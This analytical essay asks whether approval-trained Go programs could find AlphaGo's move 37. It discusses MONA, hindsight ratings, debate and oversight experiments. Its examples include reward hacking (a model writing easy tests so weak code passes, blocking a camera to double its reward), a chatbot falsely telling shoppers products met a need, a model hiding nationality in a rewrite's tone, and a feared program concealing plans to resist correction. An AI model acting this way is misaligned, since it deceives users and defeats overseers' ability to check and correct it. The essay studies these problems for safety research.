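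The order of B and A is the most certain part of the ranking, since search added hundreds of points to AlphaGo and to the chess programs that Ruoss and colleagues tested. Design A and a careful version of Design C are too close to rank. Last place is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how long training runs. A program that had drifted far from human play might choose the fifth-line shoulder hit, but it would have no better reason for that move than for its many bad ones.

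Today's professionals would be better raters than those of 2016. Shin Jinseo beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz, in *go lives*, describes as roughly one extra move at the start. Raters that good would raise the limit on Designs A and B, but would not be enough to fix Design C.

Researchers could afford to test the ranking on a 9-by-9 board. They could recruit amateurs ranked 1 dan and 5 dan, collect the same number of comparisons from each group, and train all the designs from one imitative network. They would train another copy of that network on wins and losses. Each program would then play its own raters and the other programs. With 400 games per pairing, the margin of error for evenly matched players is about 35 Elo points, small enough to detect the larger gaps in the table.

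The experiment should vary both the raters' rank and the number of comparisons. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan rank with roughly 230 Elo points, so the two groups of raters should differ by about 900 points, at least on the full board. If the raters' skill limits the programs they train, the programs should differ in strength by most of that amount. If over-optimisation is the main problem, the raters' rank should matter less, more comparisons should help, and longer training should eventually make the program worse.

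The researchers would also need a standard that does not depend on opinion. *Analysing KataGo* cites earlier work on awari, a board game with a database of perfect play. Measured against that database, two leading programs that people had thought nearly perfect chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. Go endgames small enough to solve exactly could serve the same purpose, and a strong engine could judge the openings. Researchers could then find good moves that the raters had rejected and count how often each design played them.

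Results on a small board would overstate Design B's strength, because its search reaches the end of the game sooner. Repeating the experiment on a 13-by-13 board would show how quickly that advantage shrinks as the benefit of a move appears further ahead than the search can reach.

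## Approval given before and after the outcome is known

All three designs for an approval-trained AlphaGo use raters who judge moves before they know how the game ends. The same raters could teach the program to play move 37 if they judged afterwards, because they would know what the move had led to, even though they would be no better at Go.

### Rating the recipe and rating the cake

In Silver and Sutton's cake example, the expert who reads the recipe and the person who eats the cake both give an opinion, but only the expert's is a prejudgement. *Hindsight approval* is a judgement that someone makes after seeing a move's consequences.

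Professionals gave AlphaGo approval both before and after the outcome was known. Fan Hui, for example, apparently went from thinking move 37 was "just bad" to praising the program's ideas within six months. The change probably came partly from study and partly from knowing the result.

How much the result counts makes a large difference to what a program would learn. Suppose a rater scores moves from −1 to 1. Before play continues she gives the shoulder hit −0.2 and a conventional move 0.1. Suppose also that AlphaGo wins 60% of games after the shoulder hit and 55% after the conventional move. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the average results are 0.2 and 0.1. If she later gives the result a weight of w and her first opinion a weight of 1 − w, her average rating of the shoulder hit is

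−0.2(1 − w) + 0.2w.

The conventional move stays at 0.1 whatever the weight w on the result, so the shoulder hit overtakes it only when w is above 0.75. A rater who gave the result half the weight would still teach the program to avoid move 37. If she gave it all the weight, her ratings would only repeat the win signal, and her knowledge of Go would not affect them.

Ratings given after a game can also be more informative than the result alone, because a rater can fault one move in a lost game without marking down the rest. But she might excuse a real mistake because the program won, as people may have done with move 48 of the fifth game.

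### One step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately keep outcomes away from the rater. Their method, MONA, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of immediate and expected future rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here s is the situation and a is the action. The first term is any immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. An action gets no credit in training for later rewards, so any long-range planning has to come from the forecast. In Go the first term is zero until the last move, so a program trained this way would learn almost entirely from forecasts.

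MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a program earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks need several steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. In one of the team's experiments, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. A judge scored the tests for correctness, and the code earned points for passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which let poor code pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same scores and produced a lower measured reward but better code, because the model gained nothing from making a test easy when it wrote the test.

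The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer to give it room to improve, so this experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between the two kinds of training in another of the original experiments, a puzzle in which a program pushes a box into a hole.

MONA does nothing about hacks that take one step. A chatbot, for example, can flatter a user in a single answer.

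As a compromise, the program can learn from the rewards of the next few steps plus the overseer's approval of what it does after them. In Go, this roughly means asking the rater about the game some moves later. With no delay, she judges the shoulder hit itself. If the delay is long enough for the game to end, the result under the rules replaces her judgment. In the box puzzle, looking further ahead made the program better at the task until it learned to block the camera watching the hole and collect the reward twice. A longer delay carries less risk in Go because there is no camera to block.

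### Six kinds of approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the forecast, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to a Go professional rating move 37 in 2016.

| How the overseer decides | Would she have approved move 37? |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the task would go if she finished it herself | Almost certainly not |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the program continues | Probably not |
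| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | Doubtful, unless the predictor had learned from wins |
| Finishes the task herself in a simulator and uses the result | Perhaps, after thousands of games |
| Lets the program finish in a simulator and uses the result | Yes, if the move is good |
| Lets the program finish in reality and uses the result | Yes, if the move is good |

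The policy improvement theorem assumes the first kind of approval. Under the second kind, the program may play the rest of the game better than the overseer could, but she still has to see why its move helps. Farquhar and colleagues used the second kind in their main experiments. Their concession that move 37 might be impossible to reach applies most clearly to these two kinds of approval.

In 2016, AlphaGo was almost the only stronger predictor available, and it had learned from wins. The team also warns that a stronger predictor may predict that a hack will score well and recommend it for that reason. This is harmless in Go, because a move that reliably scores well is a good move.

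The fourth kind of approval is the first that depends on outcomes. If the shoulder hit raised a professional's own chance of winning by two percentage points, she would have to play about 4,800 games after the shoulder hit and as many after the alternative for the difference to exceed the usual margin of error. AlphaGo's fast playouts were an automated and much cruder version of this test.

The last two kinds are practically the same in Go, where the simulator is another board with the same rules. Outside Go, a simulator leaves out parts of the world, and a program trained in it has no incentive to exploit those parts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* describes the whole scale as an open problem and begins to test it with approval that a program has learned to predict. It is not yet clear how much outcome information an overseer can use before the protection fails.

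### The case for accepting the limit

Move 37 shows the value of strategies that people do not understand, but Go has an exact definition of winning. If a strange move wins more games than the alternatives, it is better, even if nobody knows why. When the reward only approximates what people want, a strange strategy that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the scoring. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably tell which.

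Suppose that of every 100 strange strategies a program might find, one is actually good, five exploit a flaw, and only these six score highly. A strange strategy with a high score is then good only one time in six. Using such strategies does more good than harm only if the benefit of a good one is more than five times the harm of an exploit. Go has no exploits, so the same policy does no harm there.

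In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained on points drove in circles while its boat was on fire, because this scored more than racing. A person rating each turn the boat made would have objected long before anyone had to redesign the scoring.

An alternative to giving up good moves is to penalise bad behaviour that a monitor detects, but this training also rewards bad behaviour the monitor misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to using weak antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria alive.

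The MONA paper does not recommend its method for the systems of early 2025. According to the paper, monitoring would usually catch hacks before they did catastrophic harm, and the loss in performance would be justified only for much more capable systems, or where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. This is a sensible limit, since a Go program trained with MONA would lose playing strength for protection it does not need.

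### The case against it

Silver and Sutton propose that programs learn from outcomes while people adjust which outcomes count. For a user who wants to get fitter, a network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then change the mixture according to the user's satisfaction. A little human feedback could thus guide a lot of learning. They argue that people could correct a bad reward gradually, and that a program could detect their distress and change its behavior. Real-world trials also take time, which would slow a program's improvement. They accept that such programs give people fewer chances to intervene and may be harder to interpret, and they do not guarantee that the rewards will match what people want.

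Critics replied in 2025 that choosing between rewards does not help if a sufficiently capable program would do harm whichever one it pursued. It could raise a user's fitness scores by forcing the user to exercise. Adding satisfaction to the reward would give it a reason to pressure people into reporting that they were satisfied. Programmers can correct the boat because they can see it circling, but correction may not work on a program that expects it and hides its plans until it can resist.

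This criticism is a concern for supporters of MONA because plans that people do not understand are part of what would make such a program useful. A method that rules them out may produce systems too weak to compete. The disagreement is largely about whether people will notice a bad reward in time, which the example of Go cannot settle because its reward needs no correction.

Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo, who in 2020 questioned the value of short-sighted training. One argument against such training is that it could have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. The program's developers needed only a rule for deciding who had won, but with foresight approval they would have needed people who understood the advantages of each of its moves.

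Another argument is that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted program. Take any set of approval scores M(s, a), and define an ordinary reward as

R = M(s, a) − max M(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next position in which the program has to move, and the maximum is over its moves there. Suppose a rater gives move A 0.6 and move B 0.4. The best follow-up to A gets 0.5, the best follow-up to B gets 0.9, and the game ends after the follow-up. A program that adds up R over both moves gets a total of (0.6 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.6 by starting with A, and (0.4 − 0.9) + 0.9 = 0.4 by starting with B. It chooses A, as would a program trained only on the immediate approval.

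A program whose reward consists of its raters' opinions is therefore still limited by those opinions, even if it looks ahead. A far-sighted program trained on this reward would miss move 37 too. It would differ from a short-sighted program if it could tamper with the ratings, which is the danger MONA's supporters worry about.

Giving approval before the outcome is known may not prevent manipulation either. Suppose a program writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge how well the first paragraph serves the book, a rater may have to imagine the rest in detail, and the propaganda could then influence her. If she imagines less, the program can't manipulate her this way, but her ratings are also less useful for training it to carry out long plans.

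Supporters answer that small mistakes in approval do less damage than small mistakes in a reward. A person might misjudge one turn of the boat but would not approve of circling forever. This is convincing where each step of the bad behaviour looks bad. But distrust of actions with no visible purpose, which would have stopped the boat, would also have counted against the shoulder hit.

### Showing raters a simulated outcome

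A compromise is to predict the consequences and show them to the rater before she judges. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. They distinguish two estimates of how much a user will benefit. The *foresight value* is the benefit the user expects, given what the chatbot has led her to believe. The *hindsight value* comes from a separate model of the world, which predicts what will happen without relying on the chatbot's claims.

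Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to raise expectations. One told a shopper who needed a screen with 8K resolution that two products had it, when none did. A chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase said truthfully that none of the products qualified. Language models supplied the ratings during training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
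|---|---|---|
| Users' rating straight after the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Users' rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The clearest example is in the first row, where people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one of them left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Adding more raters of the same kind would not have corrected the ratings, but telling the raters one fact about the purchase did.

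For move 37, the equivalent would be to have AlphaGo play both sides to the end many times and show the professional the results. If Black won 600 of 1,000 games, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, she would have good reason to approve. But her approval would be based on the count of wins, which the developers could train on without her. A shopper can still add information after seeing the outcome, because only she knows how much she likes what she bought, whereas a Go rater can add almost nothing about a finished game except which moves deserve the credit.

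Farquhar and colleagues think hindsight feedback will be unsafe for much more capable systems. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept them. In the invented data, knowing the nationality helped the model decide correctly. When the team based approval of each rewrite on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewrite.

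Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort a simulation that ignores its claims. The loan experiment suggests that this protection is limited, because the simulation still has to include what someone does after reading the program's output, and the program can influence that. Liang and colleagues also expect long tasks with many stages to need a more adaptive simulation than theirs. Both difficulties are small in Go, because a program can simulate whole games under exact rules and cannot win by influencing a reader.

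### A single line of argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different kind of help, in which two programs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's errors. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper presents as a claim that needs testing.

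"AI safety via debate" uses Go as its main example. A novice who sees AlphaZero's move cannot tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, the first copy can answer it, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score. The full reason for a move is an enormous tree of possible replies, but a single path is evidence about the whole tree if both sides choose their moves well.

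In logical notation, a debate with one move and one reply asks whether

∃x ∀y H(x, y).

This means that there is a move x such that, for every reply y, the judge H favours the player who chose x. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With perfect debaters and enough turns, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since no trained program is a perfect debater. In their one experiment, a simple program classified handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

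Much of the Go example's force comes from the final score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules replace the human judge. A debate that runs to the end of a game is therefore a simulated outcome, the fifth kind of approval in the table. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also treats two-player games as debates about who is winning, but acknowledges that few problems come in that form.

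### Tests with advisers

Researchers can use chess to test whether a weaker player can use advice from stronger ones whose motives are unclear. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed giving a player both a friendly and a hostile adviser and letting the advisers debate. It points out that perfect play in some endgames looks weird to people, so an honest adviser has to be convincing as well as right. A hostile adviser can also say anything an honest one can.

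Amateurs later tried something similar in two informal games. In each, a weaker player faced a computer with advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The player in the first game won, despite believing at the end that one of the liars was probably the honest adviser. The honest adviser once proposed a sacrifice to reach a simpler ending, but everyone distrusted it because it looked like a trick, and the player chose another move.

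The player in the second game was nearly a beginner and lost. The advisers could discuss little beyond a move or two with someone so inexperienced, so they argued from general principles, which made good advice harder to defend. With time running out, the player took a rook with a knight while Black's queen was under attack, and White took the queen. The honest adviser had called the move a horrible blunder, and looking one move ahead would have exposed the error. Two games with human advisers are too few to establish how often such help works, but they show that a judge may not have time to use it.

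Larger experiments have mostly used questions instead of games. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered questions about a story with the help of people who could quote from it. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing from only one. Debate had no clear benefit when the debaters were AIs, partly because they quoted less useful evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker language models as judges, and on some tasks they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

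*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debate and three other kinds of oversight with judges and debaters of different strengths. It warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best of the four at a given gap in strength, but all four became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger. The 2026 paper's own experiments are closer to approval training because they use the judge's verdict to reward a stronger model's answer, and debate helped in those experiments.

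The nearest parallel to move 37 is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which had people and weaker language models judge debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's judgements improved, especially when they had been less confident, while the language models' results were mixed. Many of the experts who saw move 37 were unsure of it, so debate might have helped them.

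### Whether help would have won approval for move 37

On the day of the game, Kierulf explained how Black gained territory from the shoulder hit. An advocate for the move could have used that explanation, and a critic could have replied that Black was conceding too much along the side. The two could then have played out the line they disagreed about.

Because the move's benefit lay so far ahead, the debaters might have had to play on for a hundred moves or more, and one game would still have been weak evidence. If Black wins 60% of games between equal players after move 37, White would still win a single game 40% of the time. Black would win a majority of 101 independent games about 98% of the time, but a rater who relies on that majority is again using the win signal.

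A shorter debate might still have persuaded a doubtful professional that the shoulder hit at move 37 was about as good as the conventional move, which is close to KataGo's later evaluation. Evenly split ratings would not have trained the program to avoid the shoulder hit. The main obstacle would then have been getting the program to propose a move with such a low prior probability.
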